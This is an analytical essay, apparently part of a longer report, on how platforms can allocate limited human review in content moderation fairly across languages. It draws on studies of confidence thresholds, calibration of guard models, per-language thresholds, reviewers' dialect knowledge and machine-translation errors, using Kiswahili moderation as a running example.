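In a survey of about 70,000 Mexican households, poverty was easier to predict in cities than in the countryside. By collecting more facts about rural households, the researchers could equalize both the false positive rate and the false negative rate between the two groups. They could also equalize both rates between groups in the German loan records and in a set of heart patients. With US income data, no available combination of facts equalized both rates for white and non-white people.

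Choosing individual people to re-evaluate generally gave lower error rates than setting a re-evaluation budget for each group at the same cost. This suggests that a platform trying to improve detection in Kiswahili should look for Kiswahili posts whose classification is doubtful instead of reviewing a fixed share of all Kiswahili posts.

Bakker, Noriega-Campero and colleagues (2019), in *On Fairness in Budget-Constrained Decision Making*, worked out where the limits should be. They wanted each group to have the same false negative rate, β, which they defined as the average of 1 minus the score among the true positives. In moderation, the true positives are the harmful posts. If the scores are calibrated, a post with score h is harmful with probability h, so it adds h(1 − h) to the group's expected misses. Dividing by the group's base rate, b, and setting the result equal to β gives the two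 limits:

limits = ½ ± ½√(1 − 4βb)

With β = 0.3 and a base rate of 10%, the system stops collecting information once a score falls below 3.1% or rises above 96.9%. With a base rate of 0.3%, the limits are 0.09% and 99.91%. If the classifier gives every Kiswahili post a score of 0.3%, they all fall between these limits, and the platform has to examine every post further. Equalizing misses in this way requires a lot of further review when harm is rare and the signal is weak.

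Choosing which cases to re-evaluate can also narrow the gap between groups in one kind of error while widening it in the other. In one synthetic dataset, compared with using all the available information, the method reduced the gap in false negative rates from 9.7 percentage points to 0.4 but increased the gap in false positive rates from 4.2 points to 22.1.

A gap can also close because errors rise in the group that had fewer, as the results for eight types of Mexican household show. When the classifier had every fact, its false negative rate was about 31% to 34% for households with children and 49% to 56% for those without. With the stopping limits, the rates were 44% to 47% and 50% to 54%. The limits cut the amount of information by three-quarters, but almost all of the narrowing came from extra errors on households with children. A platform could similarly equalize its detection rates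 by reviewing less English content, without making anyone in Nairobi safer.

Equalizing errors at one budget may not keep them equal at another. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) reports that, for many methods of reducing bias, measured fairness varies widely with the available resources. Cai and colleagues also cite earlier work in which equalizing error rates harmed the groups it was meant to protect.

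In *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*, Bakker, Tu and colleagues (2021) make a moral argument for collecting more information about people who are hard to classify. In a criminal trial, the prosecution has to find enough evidence, and the defendant isn't penalized if it doesn't. They argue that a decision-maker should likewise bear the burden of uncertainty and keep collecting information until its decisions are equally likely to be wrong for everyone.

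The argument is appealing for wrongful removals, where the platform is in the position of the prosecutor, but it works badly for rare harm. If 0.3% of Kiswahili posts are threats, a platform that leaves up every post has only a 0.3% chance of being wrong about each one. It would meet a standard of 1% expected error for every post while missing every threat. The standard would have to count misses separately or give them more weight.

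### When reviewing a post is worth the cost

To apply the lending rule to moderation, we have to change what counts as a cost. Removing a post costs the platform almost nothing, so the price of a loan has no direct counterpart. What matters is the harm from mistakes. Let a missed harmful post cost 10, a wrongful removal 2, and a review 1, and suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes. Then:

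aggregate welfare = 10 × harmful posts caught − 2 × harmless posts removed − number of reviews

If a post has a probability h of being harmful, leaving it up has an expected loss of 10h and removing it has an expected loss of 2(1 − h). Reviewing it has a loss of 1 whether or not it is harmful.

| Probability of harm | Leave up | Remove | Review | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003 | 0.03 | 1.99 | 1 | Leave up |
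| 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.90 | 1 | Leave up |
| 0.17 | 1.70 | 1.66 | 1 | Review |
| 0.30 | 3.00 | 1.40 | 1 | Review |
| 0.80 | 8.00 | 0.40 | 1 | Remove |

Review has a lower expected loss than leaving the post up when h is above 0.1, and a lower expected loss than removing it when h is below 0.5, so it is worthwhile only between those two probabilities. The upper limit comes from the formula that Cortes-Gomez and colleagues derived, with the loss from a wrongful removal in place of the price of the resource. Review reduces expected loss the most when h is one in six, where leaving the post up and removing it would be equally bad.

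The limits depend heavily on the assumed penalties, and a miss may not be five times as bad as a wrongful removal. In *How do you feel?*, Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues (2023) asked 160 people how strongly they agreed or disagreed with a fictional platform's decisions on 40 tweets. They minded more when the platform acted against a harmless post than when it missed hate speech. If we swap the two penalties, giving a miss 2 and a wrongful removal 10, review is worthwhile for probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9. A classifier with a weak signal rarely gives such high scores, so even fewer posts in poorly served languages would get a review.

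The survey isn't a good reason to swap the costs, though. Its participants were English-speaking social media users recruited online, and people who have received threats might answer differently. The tweets were also examples of hate speech in general, while a platform has to deal with everything from insults to plans for violence. It would make more sense to use different costs for different harms.

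### Languages where the score carries no information

A classifier that cannot tell harmful posts from harmless ones gives every post a score equal to the base rate. If 0.3% of Kiswahili posts are harmful, every post gets 0.003, far below the 0.1 at which review becomes worthwhile. The rule therefore selects no Kiswahili posts for review, even though this is the language the platform knows least about.

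If three of 1,000 such posts are harmful, leaving them all up results in a loss of 30. Reviewing them all prevents that loss but results in a larger one of 1,000. Reviewers who pick posts at random read about 333 for each harmful one they find.

Now suppose the platform can buy a better first-stage score for 5. That might pay for running a larger language model over all 1,000 posts, or for these posts' share of the cost of training a classifier on good Kiswahili examples. The new score picks out ten posts, each with a 0.3 probability of harm, including all three harmful ones. Reviewing them costs 10, for a total of 15, half the cost of doing nothing. Removing all ten without review would wrongly remove seven harmless posts, for a total of 19.

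The better score would still be useful if it were somewhat less accurate. If the ten posts included only two of the three harmful ones, the total cost would be 25, still below 30. If they included only one, it would be 35, and the platform would do better to leave everything up.

Human review is therefore not necessarily most useful for the group about which the classifier provides the least information. Spending money on a better classifier for that group may be very worthwhile, since it would help reviewers choose which cases to re-evaluate.

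The answer is different when harm is common. The table shows the share of posts with a probability of harm between 0.1 and 0.5, using the earlier bell-curve model with scores properly adjusted for noise.

| Signal strength (γ) | When 16% of posts are harmful | When 0.3% of posts are harmful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 18% | 0.65% |
| 0.4 | 44% | 0.28% |
| 0.1 | 75% | almost none |
| 0 | 100% | none |

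When 16% of posts are harmful, a weaker signal leaves more posts in doubt and worth reviewing. Lending is similar, where a large share of applicants without credit histories are good borrowers. But a weaker signal makes fewer posts look suspicious enough to review when only 0.3% are harmful.

A platform's general flow of posts resembles the right-hand column, but some of its queues may resemble the left. Suppose 16% of the Kiswahili posts that users report are harmful, and the classifier can't distinguish them from the rest. Leaving a post up has an expected loss of 1.6 and removing it has a slightly higher one, so each review reduces the expected loss by 0.6. For such a queue, human review in the language where the classifier is least informative makes good sense, although it doesn't help people who don't report the threats they receive.

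Reviewing every post can also be worthwhile when the harm is very serious. At a base rate of 0.003, it is worthwhile if missing a harmful post is more than about 333 times as bad as having to do one review. That ratio would be absurd for mild insults but reasonable for credible plans to kill someone.

The calculation also assumes that the platform knows the base rate. If the platform never reviews random Kiswahili posts, it may go on believing that 0.3% are harmful when the true figure is ten times higher. Some random reviews are worth doing even though they lose money by this calculation, just as the lender in Cai and colleagues' model has to check some applicants to learn what checks reveal. Reviewers' decisions can also improve the classifier, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

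### Total welfare and equal detection

Suppose the platform also has 1,000 English posts, three of them harmful, and its English classifier picks ten posts that each have a 0.3 probability of being harmful. Reviewers have time for ten posts, and the platform removes only posts that a reviewer has judged harmful. Reviewing one of the ten English posts finds 0.3 harmful posts on average, while reviewing a Kiswahili post finds 0.003. To equalize the detection rates, the platform would have to do 100 Kiswahili reviews for each English one.

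Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) show in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* that when one group is harder to predict and the groups have equal base rates, requiring equal detection rates can send most of a scarce resource to that group. If the predictions for that group are bad enough, almost all of the resource is wasted, and the loss compared with the most efficient plan has no upper bound.

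Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a compromise based on proportional fairness, which maximizes the size-weighted average of the logarithm of each group's successes. Doubling the number of harmful posts found in one language therefore counts as much as doubling it in another language of the same size, however small the starting number. For two equal-sized groups with calibrated predictions, they prove that the compromise keeps at least half of the highest possible total. The table applies the three rules to the ten reviews. Its entries are long-run averages, so they can be fractions.

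| Goal | English reviews | Kiswahili reviews | Harmful posts found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total | 10 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Equal detection rates | 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.06 |
| Proportional fairness | 5 | 5 | 1.52 |

Equal detection here means finding about 1% of the harmful posts in each language. Proportional fairness finds far more, but nearly all of them are in English, and the detection rate in Kiswahili is only 0.5%. Bachmat and Livni Navon also suggest comparing what each group gets with what it would get from the entire resource. In this example, that leads to the same even split.

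All of these rules treat the classifier's predictions as fixed. If the platform instead pays 5 for the better Kiswahili score, a review in either language finds 0.3 harmful posts on average. Ten reviews split evenly between the two languages then find three harmful posts, as many as when all ten went to English, and the detection rate is 50% in both languages.

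## Using the classifier's own confidence to decide

Many systems use a simpler rule than those in the previous section and send a reviewer the posts the classifier is unsure about. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to the answer it chose. If it gives one post a 97% chance of being harmful and another a 3% chance, its confidence is 97% for both, because it would call the second one harmless. With a confidence threshold of 90%, the system decides alone on posts with a harm probability below 10% or above 90%, and a reviewer gets the rest. Coverage is the share of posts the system decides alone. Unlike the value-of-review rule, the confidence rule treats a missed threat and a wrongful removal as equally bad.

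Re-evaluating the classifier's least confident answers works well if they include most of its mistakes. Suppose two groups have 100 posts each, and the classifier makes 10 errors in the first group and 20 in the second. Reviewers who never make mistakes re-evaluate the 15 posts in each group that the classifier is least confident about. Those posts include all 10 errors in the first group but only 5 of the 20 in the second, so 15 errors in the second group remain uncorrected.

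| | First group | Second group | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors before review | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Errors after review | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Accuracy on posts the system decides alone | 100% | 82% | 91% |

Review halves total errors and helps both groups, but the gap between them grows from 10 points to 15. A platform that tracked only the average would see the accuracy of its automatic decisions rise from 85% to 91% and might consider this a success.

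### What happened on five datasets

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens with real classifiers. It used five datasets in which classifiers were known to rely on a misleading clue. In one, a set of celebrity photos, most blond people are women, so a classifier meant to identify hair colour partly identifies gender instead. It does worst on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of about 163,000 training photos.

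The CivilComments dataset contains 448,000 comments on online articles. Comments that mention Christianity are mostly harmless, so classifiers tend to miss the toxic ones. The word "gay" has the opposite effect and raises toxicity scores. The group on which the classifier is least accurate contains only toxic comments, so its accuracy on that group is also the share of those toxic comments it detects.

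| Dataset | Task | Worst-served group | Accuracy in that group as coverage fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA | Hair colour in photos | Blond men | Fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Toxic comments mentioning Christianity | Rose and fell, with little gain |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Waterbirds shown on land | Rose and fell, with little gain |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung in X-rays | Patients with fluid but no medical device | Rose and fell, with little gain |
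| MultiNLI | How one sentence relates to another | Unrelated pairs containing words like "never" | Rose slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as coverage fell. On MultiNLI, cutting coverage to half raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between those two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

Jones and colleagues also compared each classifier with an even-handed benchmark, which makes the same number of right and wrong automatic decisions but spreads them over the groups without favouring any. In the example with two groups, half of all errors remain after review, so the benchmark would leave 5 errors in the first group and 10 in the second, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 5. The real classifiers did substantially worse than this benchmark on the worst-served groups.

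These figures cover only the automatic decisions, so accuracy can fall even when review removes errors. If the 15 least certain posts in the second group had included only 2 errors, review would have cut the total from 20 errors to 18, but accuracy on the automatic decisions would have fallen from 80% to 79%. This is because the classifier would have already judged 13 of the 15 reviewed posts correctly.

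### Why some groups have more confident errors

To explain the results, Jones and colleagues put confidence on a scale where a probability of 50% is 0 and a probability of 88% is 1. The formula is ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the chosen answer. They then gave right answers a plus sign and wrong answers a minus sign, and called the result the margin. With a confidence threshold of τ, the system passes on every post with a margin between −τ and τ. Its accuracy on the rest is:

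accuracy = share with margin above τ ÷ (share above τ + share below −τ)

Suppose margins in each of three groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and only the average differs between groups. The table compares deciding every post with deciding only those where the classifier's confidence is at least 88%.

| Average margin | Accuracy on all posts | Accuracy on confident posts | Coverage |
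| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 18% | 38% |

In the first group, the curve lies mostly on the positive side, so most errors are close to zero and the threshold removes them. In the third, the whole curve lies further left, and many errors are far below zero. Jones and colleagues prove that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, accuracy rises steadily with the threshold if it starts above 50% and falls steadily if it starts below. They also prove that if the worst-served group's curve has the same shape as everyone else's but lies further left, that group does no better than under the even-handed benchmark at any threshold, and usually does worse.

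The gap in accuracy before any review therefore largely determines how review changes it. So Jones and colleagues first trained the classifier for equal accuracy, using group DRO, which repeatedly adjusts the model to reduce its error on whichever group currently has the highest loss. Accuracy before review became much more similar across groups. Lowering coverage then consistently helped the worst-served group, at about the rate of the even-handed benchmark, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

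In these experiments, training for equal accuracy across groups also made the distributions of confidence more alike. The theory doesn't guarantee this, because a classifier can be equally accurate on two groups and still differ in how confident it is when it makes errors on each. The method needs training examples with group labels, which would be hard to get for a dialect that nobody has annotated.

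### Uncertainty across languages

The signals for the groups in these datasets are misleading. Weak signals should be easier to spot than misleading ones, because a well-calibrated classifier that has learned little of a language will have low confidence more often.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. Three commercial AI services identified what the user wanted, with a confidence threshold of 90%. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna answered 59% of English requests automatically, compared with 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. In every language, at least 91% of the services' automatic answers were right. The threshold therefore directed more review to languages where the models did worse, without anyone listing those languages in advance.

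But much of that review was unnecessary. Gpt-6-luna sent 32% of all Swahili requests for review even though its answer was correct, compared with 22% of English ones. When a user asked what time it was, the model identified the request correctly in both languages, but its confidence was 98% in English and 52% in Swahili. In a harder test of how two sentences relate, up to 29% of the Urdu answers accepted without review were wrong, so reviewing only low-confidence answers doesn't always catch a model's errors in other languages.

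Confidence scores help most when they separate right answers from wrong ones, which they seem to do less well in smaller languages. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gave seven open models exam questions in English and 16 African languages. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English and 60% in the African languages. The models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions on their own while keeping their error rate as low as in English. If their confidence had separated right from wrong answers perfectly, they could have answered 51%.

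Part of this gap may come from question difficulty, because confidence also works poorly on the hardest English questions. When Grimbly compared questions that were equally difficult in English, between 54% and 91% of the gap remained, depending on the method. But the models still answered the African versions less accurately, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the remaining gap comes from the confidence signal. Zhang and colleagues found more uncertain responses in low-resource languages, which suggests that disagreement between repeated answers might be a useful warning sign. Grimbly tested this, and it worked no better than the models' probabilities.

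All of these tests used tasks where no single answer was extremely common. When harm is rare, a classifier can be confident even if it can barely tell harmful posts from harmless ones. For example, the classifier that gives every Kiswahili post a 0.3% chance of being harmful is 99.7% confident that each one is harmless, so a confidence threshold would send none of them to a reviewer. Like the value-of-review rule, a confidence threshold helps more in a queue of reported posts, where harm is common.

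### Confident mistakes about women

This rule works less well when signals are misleading, even if harm is common. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four language models from Chinese companies on 421 English sentence templates, each filled in with the names of seven groups. The models averaged over 95% accuracy on the full test of hateful and harmless items. But Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 described a statement of contempt for "women like you" as personal dislike, but classified the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition that explicitly covered sex didn't close the gap.

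When the models were wrong, their average confidence didn't differ systematically between the groups. Re-evaluating the least confident answers would therefore probably catch similar shares of the mistakes about women and about everyone else. This could narrow the gap somewhat, but more abuse of women would still go undetected than abuse of others. Another of the models, MiniMax, was at least 90% confident in 84% of its mistakes, so a 90% threshold would send only 16% of them to a reviewer.

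### Guard models are often overconfident

Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, groups answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages those differences, giving more weight to groups with more answers. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured it for nine guard models on 12 datasets. The lowest average error was 14.4% for users' prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for chatbots' replies (MD-Judge). Several models gave most of their answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, so sending only answers below 90% for re-evaluation would send very few, however many were wrong.

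A model can classify well and still be badly calibrated. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8 but a calibration error of 34.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found less reliable confidence in WildGuard and the newer Qwen3Guard, although both were among the best classifiers in its tests. Its own model had an average calibration error of 8.75%.

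*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) found that the confidence of Jev, a commercial classification model, was useful for choosing moderation cases to review, but the confidence of the open model Laya was much less useful. A model can also look good by deciding fewer cases. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a version of its guard model, trained without a calibration step, that had a high F1 on the cases it decided alone but left most cases undecided. Accuracy figures for automatic decisions therefore mean little without the share of cases the model decided.

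There is little evidence on how well guard models are calibrated outside English. The closest is probably Du and colleagues' finding that models were especially overconfident on safety questions in Swahili, but they tested general language models on matching questions. Guard models are usually built from such models, so they may well have the same problem.

Recalibration, which adjusts confidence to match past accuracy, solves only part of the problem. Grimbly recalibrated the models separately for each language and cut their calibration error in the African languages from 43% to about 5%, but the share of questions they could answer at the English error rate didn't change. Recalibration can lower every confidence score of 95 to 70, but it leaves the posts in the same order, so reviewers with time for 15 posts would still get the same 15.

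In *Does System One Transfer?*, Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026) tested Jev on sentiment and emotion in Indonesian regional languages. On average, its confidence was calibrated about as well as in Indonesian, or better, but it separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The same confidence threshold therefore removed fewer errors for each item passed on. Good calibration in a language isn't enough evidence that a confidence threshold will work there.

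### A separate threshold for each language

A single confidence threshold for all languages can also perform worse than intended. In *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, Vangala and Vangala (2026) trained a small classifier to sort news articles by topic in 16 languages spoken in Africa. They wanted it to mislabel at most 10% of all articles, with people handling any it left undecided. To set the threshold, they used articles with known topics and found the probability that the correct topic met or exceeded in 90% of them. The classifier then labeled an article on its own only when exactly one topic reached that probability.

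With a single threshold set on all the languages pooled together, the system met the target on average but not in Somali, where only 79.5% of its automatic labels were correct. A separate threshold for Somali raised that to 94.4%, but the share of articles sent to human reviewers rose from 9.5% to 42.9%. That is about 33 more reviews and 15 fewer wrong labels per 100 Somali articles, which is worthwhile if the reviewers are reliable. Across all 16 languages, the share needing review rose only from 6.6% to 10.1%.

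The method also helped with languages the classifier had never seen. In a test on the sentiment of tweets, the pooled threshold let the system label 9.3% of Oromo tweets without human review, and 34% of those labels were correct, about the same as guessing among three possible answers. A separate threshold for Oromo sent 97% of the tweets to people.

Separate thresholds don't equalize the amount of review. When Yao and colleagues gave every language its own threshold, with a target of 5% errors among automatic answers, the share of requests the services decided automatically was still 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than in the average other language. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports the same limitation in its method, which caps each group's error rate but makes fewer automatic decisions for groups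 with more errors. This may be good for moderation, as long as someone is available to review the posts.

Vangala and Vangala needed only 100 to 200 labelled examples per language, but that would be too few when harm is rare. If 0.3% of posts are harmful, 200 random posts will usually contain one harmful post or none. A classifier that marks every post harmless would easily meet the 10% target. The platform would need a separate target for harmful posts, and finding 100 of them by random sampling would take about 33,000 labels.

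A new threshold also can't do much about errors that the classifier makes confidently. Suppose the platform in the first example gives all 30 reviews to the second group. The first 15 correct 5 errors, as before. If confidence doesn't help to find the errors among the other 85 posts, the next 15 reviews correct between two and three more. About 12 errors remain in the second group and all 10 in the first. The gap shrinks to about two points, mostly because the platform no longer corrects errors in the first group, but the total number of errors is 22 instead of 15.

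### Adding a fairness constraint to the rule

A system can be unfair even if its classifier and its reviewers are each equally accurate across languages, because it may send reviewers a larger share of the harmful posts in one language than in another. Suppose the classifier catches 50% of harmful posts in each of two languages and reviewers catch 90%. If reviewers see 80% of the harmful posts in the first language but only 20% in the second, and those posts are no easier or harder to judge than the rest, the system catches 82% in the first language and 58% in the second.

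Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, choose the automatic decisions and the cases for review at the same time. The system can label each post harmful, label it harmless or send it for review. The method weighs each option's chance of being right against its effect on constraints such as a review budget or a maximum gap in detection rates. It may choose at random between options for some posts, because finding the best rule without randomness can be computationally infeasible when review is limited.

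In tests on US criminal justice and income data, the method kept closer to its constraints than the alternatives did. Applying it to moderation would be harder because it needs good estimates of how likely a post is to be harmful and how likely a reviewer is to judge it correctly, and both are hardest to obtain in languages with few labelled posts. If the classifier gives every Kiswahili post the same score, a constraint can make the platform review more Kiswahili posts, but the platform can't use the score to choose which ones.

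These rules also protect only the groups someone has specified. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for usually checking only broad groups, which can hide differences between smaller ones. For example, a platform could detect threats at the same overall rate in English and Arabic but still miss most threats in one Arabic dialect.

### Checking some confident decisions at random

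A confidence rule can't catch errors the classifier makes with high confidence, so a platform also has to check some of the confident answers. In the first example, auditing 20 random posts from the 85 that the system decided alone would find three or four errors on average in the second group and none in the first. The chance of finding no errors in the second group is about 1%.

The audit would take time from other reviews. If the platform moved 5 of the second group's 15 reviews from uncertain posts to random confident ones, it would expect to correct 4.2 errors instead of 5. That small loss is worth accepting to discover that most of the group's errors are confident ones, especially if they share a cause that the platform can fix.

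Random audits work particularly well for removals. If 30% of confident removals are wrong in one dialect and 10% are wrong elsewhere, random samples of 100 removals from each group would usually show a clear difference. Finding missed harm this way takes many more reviews, because only one or two of every 1,000 unflagged posts may be harmful. Random audits of unflagged posts are therefore mainly useful for estimating how much harm the classifier misses, and will catch very few threats.

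A platform can make audits more productive by oversampling posts that contain identity words, slang or dialect features. It can also run sentence-swapping tests like Wang and Song's, which need no live posts. Both methods depend on someone suspecting the right word or group, so part of the sample should remain random. The posts should also come from the platform itself. When Vangala and Vangala set thresholds on one published part of their tweet collection and tested them on another, Moroccan Arabic fell about 10 points short of the 90% target. It met the target when they mixed the two parts before dividing them.

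## What a re-evaluation adds and what it costs the people examined

The earlier calculation of when to review a post assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. Keep its penalties of 10 for a miss, 2 for a wrongful removal and 1 for a review, but suppose that a reviewer misses a share m of harmful posts and wrongly removes a share f of harmless ones. Reviewing a post with a probability of harm h then has an expected loss of:

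1 + 10mh + 2f(1 − h)

The expected loss is still 10h for leaving the post up and 2(1 − h) for removing it. The table compares three reviewers, using invented error rates.

| Reviewer | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts removed | Probabilities of harm at which review is worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never makes mistakes | 0% | 0% | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Knows the dialect | 10% | 5% | 0.12 to 0.31 |
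| Doesn't know the dialect | 40% | 20% | None |

The third reviewer does much better than guessing. But even on the posts where a second look helps most, the reviewer prevents an average loss of only about 0.67 per post, which is less than the loss the review itself causes. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If the two tend to make the same mistakes, review is worth even less.

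### What reviewers know about the language

An extra fact sometimes changes a reviewer's judgment. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to say whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, and whether it offended them personally. One group saw only the tweet. A second also saw which dialect a program had assigned to it, and a third received instructions to consider the author's likely race, which the program inferred from the dialect.

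Without information about dialect or race, workers said in 42.5% of their ratings of tweets in African American English that the tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when they saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider race. Only the instructions about race significantly reduced how often workers were offended themselves.

Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on existing collections of tweets whose annotators had not been told each tweet's dialect. One classifier flagged 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in the English typical of white users. A reviewer who sees only the text may well confirm many of these false flags. Adding a dialect label takes almost no effort and could make the second review more accurate.

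The experiment doesn't show that the new ratings were more accurate, though, because there were no correct answers to compare them with. Some workers may have excused tweets that were abusive. About 75% of the workers said they were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Ratings from people who speak the dialect would have been a better test.

A label also doesn't help a reviewer who can't understand the words. In *Content Moderation in the Global South*, Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua through interviews and a survey of 562 social media users. They found that platforms often assign reviewers posts in unfamiliar dialects. A Tunisian reviewer might have to judge posts from the Gulf. Kenyans review most Kiswahili content, including posts from Tanzania, because outsourcing companies hire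 locally to avoid dealing with visas.

Rules can differ between countries too. TikTok allowed Kenyans to post about khat, a plant that people chew as a stimulant, but removed similar videos from Tanzania. Reviewers told Elswah and colleagues that they often forgot which interpretation applied where. They also had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. In an eight-hour shift with an hour's break, that leaves 25 to 36 seconds for each item, which is little time to look up an unfamiliar expression.

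Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 specialists in the same four languages for *Think Outside the Data* and heard similar complaints. One said their company had assigned Kenyan reviewers posts in Swahili dialects they didn't understand. Companies try to match posts with suitable reviewers, but the software that identifies languages often fails on smaller ones.

At worst, a reviewer only repeats what the software could have worked out alone. *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) recounts how Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, reviewed TikTok videos in languages such as Luo, Kikuyu and Dinka. He usually left a video up if nothing looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and he took it down if many people had. Software can count reports more cheaply, and a count doesn't distinguish a threat from an unpopular opinion, whether a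 person or software makes it.

Some reviewers recognize abuse that other speakers of the language may miss. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that "you are my sweetheart" can seem harmless to the mostly male workers companies hire to label comments. Women who had experienced sexual harassment recognized such comments as part of a pattern. The researcher's team also identified "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear a burqa. A fluent speaker who didn't know that usage could easily miss the insult.

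A platform that hires reviewers with this knowledge can still leave harmful posts up if its rules don't cover them. Former Quechua reviewers told Elswah and colleagues that they had left such posts up because the rules had no Spanish equivalent for the terms used. Tamil users said that US-based platforms ignored caste-based harassment because caste wasn't on the list of protected characteristics.

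The interviews show how re-evaluation can fail, but not how often it does. The two studies also aren't fully independent, since Elswah worked on both. CDT's *Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (2024), an earlier report from the same project, draws on only 23 interviews and 143 survey responses from Kenya and Tanzania. Chamisa's company makes moderation tools for African languages, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. But the accounts of reviewers working in unfamiliar dialects cover several languages and more than one company, so they are unlikely to be isolated cases.

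### Reading a post in translation

Some reviewers never see the original post. Iyer (2025) writes in *Lost in Translation*, a summary of the project's Tamil report, that platforms often machine-translate content into English and don't tell reviewers what language it was in. A reviewer who doesn't know that a post was written in Tamil has no particular reason to suspect that an odd phrase is a mistranslated insult. A representative of one company told Elswah and colleagues that it sometimes translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review.

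Lien and Vishwanath (2025), in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, tested the effect with four borderline Mandarin posts from a leaked Facebook document, which included the translations Facebook had made with Google Translate. They asked 88 Mandarin speakers in Taiwan to judge the originals and 175 English speakers in the US to judge the translations. One post meant "You go die" but was translated as "Monkey".

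In three of the four cases, Mandarin speakers who read the original post were more likely to say it broke the rules than English speakers who read the translation. In the fourth, the translation, "Die loyal fans", seemed worse to English speakers than the original did to Mandarin speakers. Three of the four differences were statistically significant, including the fourth. Translation errors can therefore cause both missed harm and wrongful removals.

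Four posts are too few to show how common these errors are, and they came from a document about problematic content. Nobody in the study judged a good English translation, so some of the difference may come from living in Taiwan or the US rather than from translation. The researchers excluded people who objected to two or more harmless statements, such as birthday greetings. This removed 36% of the English respondents but only 12% of the Mandarin ones. Machine translation has improved since the document leaked.

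Adding more reviewers can't fix errors introduced by translation. If translation removes the threat from 30% of threatening posts, reviewers who read only the translations can't reliably catch more than the other 70%. A classifier that uses the same translations will miss many of the same posts.

Translating a post first can still work better than using a classifier trained on little data in that language. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study of toxic content, found that systems that translated posts first did better in 13 of 16 languages than classifiers trained on other kinds of data. But the benefit was larger for languages with more resources and better translation, so it was smallest where platforms most need help. On posts translated from low-resource languages, ordinary classifiers did better than large language models in six of seven comparisons. Replacing the classifier with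 a more general model may therefore make the re-evaluation less accurate.

Local variation also causes problems for machine translation. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate handled outdated forms of Sheng, a fast-changing mixture of Swahili and English, better than current ones. Tanzanian researchers complained that it favoured Kenyan Sheng over standard Tanzanian Swahili. The Nairobi man's comment might therefore translate poorly, while a native speaker from the same city might recognize the joke in a few seconds.

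### Second models that repeat the first one's mistakes

A second model is cheap and fast, and Meta already uses one for many of its second reviews. A second model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will add to the first classifier's results. Suppose a classifier misses 50 of 100 threats in Kiswahili, and the platform removes a post if either the classifier or a second examiner flags it.

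| Second examiner | Threats caught working alone | Missed threats that it catches | Total caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model that makes mostly the same mistakes | 55 | 5 | 55 |
| Reviewer whose mistakes are unrelated | 40 | 20 | 70 |

The reviewer is less accurate than the model but adds four times as many detected threats. The platform would also remove any harmless posts that either one flagged, so it would have to check that detecting the extra threats was worth the extra wrongful removals.

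Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this overlap on a different task, judging essays, chatbot replies and other texts against lists of criteria. Their first-stage models were Jev, the commercial classification model mentioned earlier, and Decider, an open model from Perplexity. Both return probabilities without explanation. The second-stage models, from three other companies, were language models that can reason before they answer.

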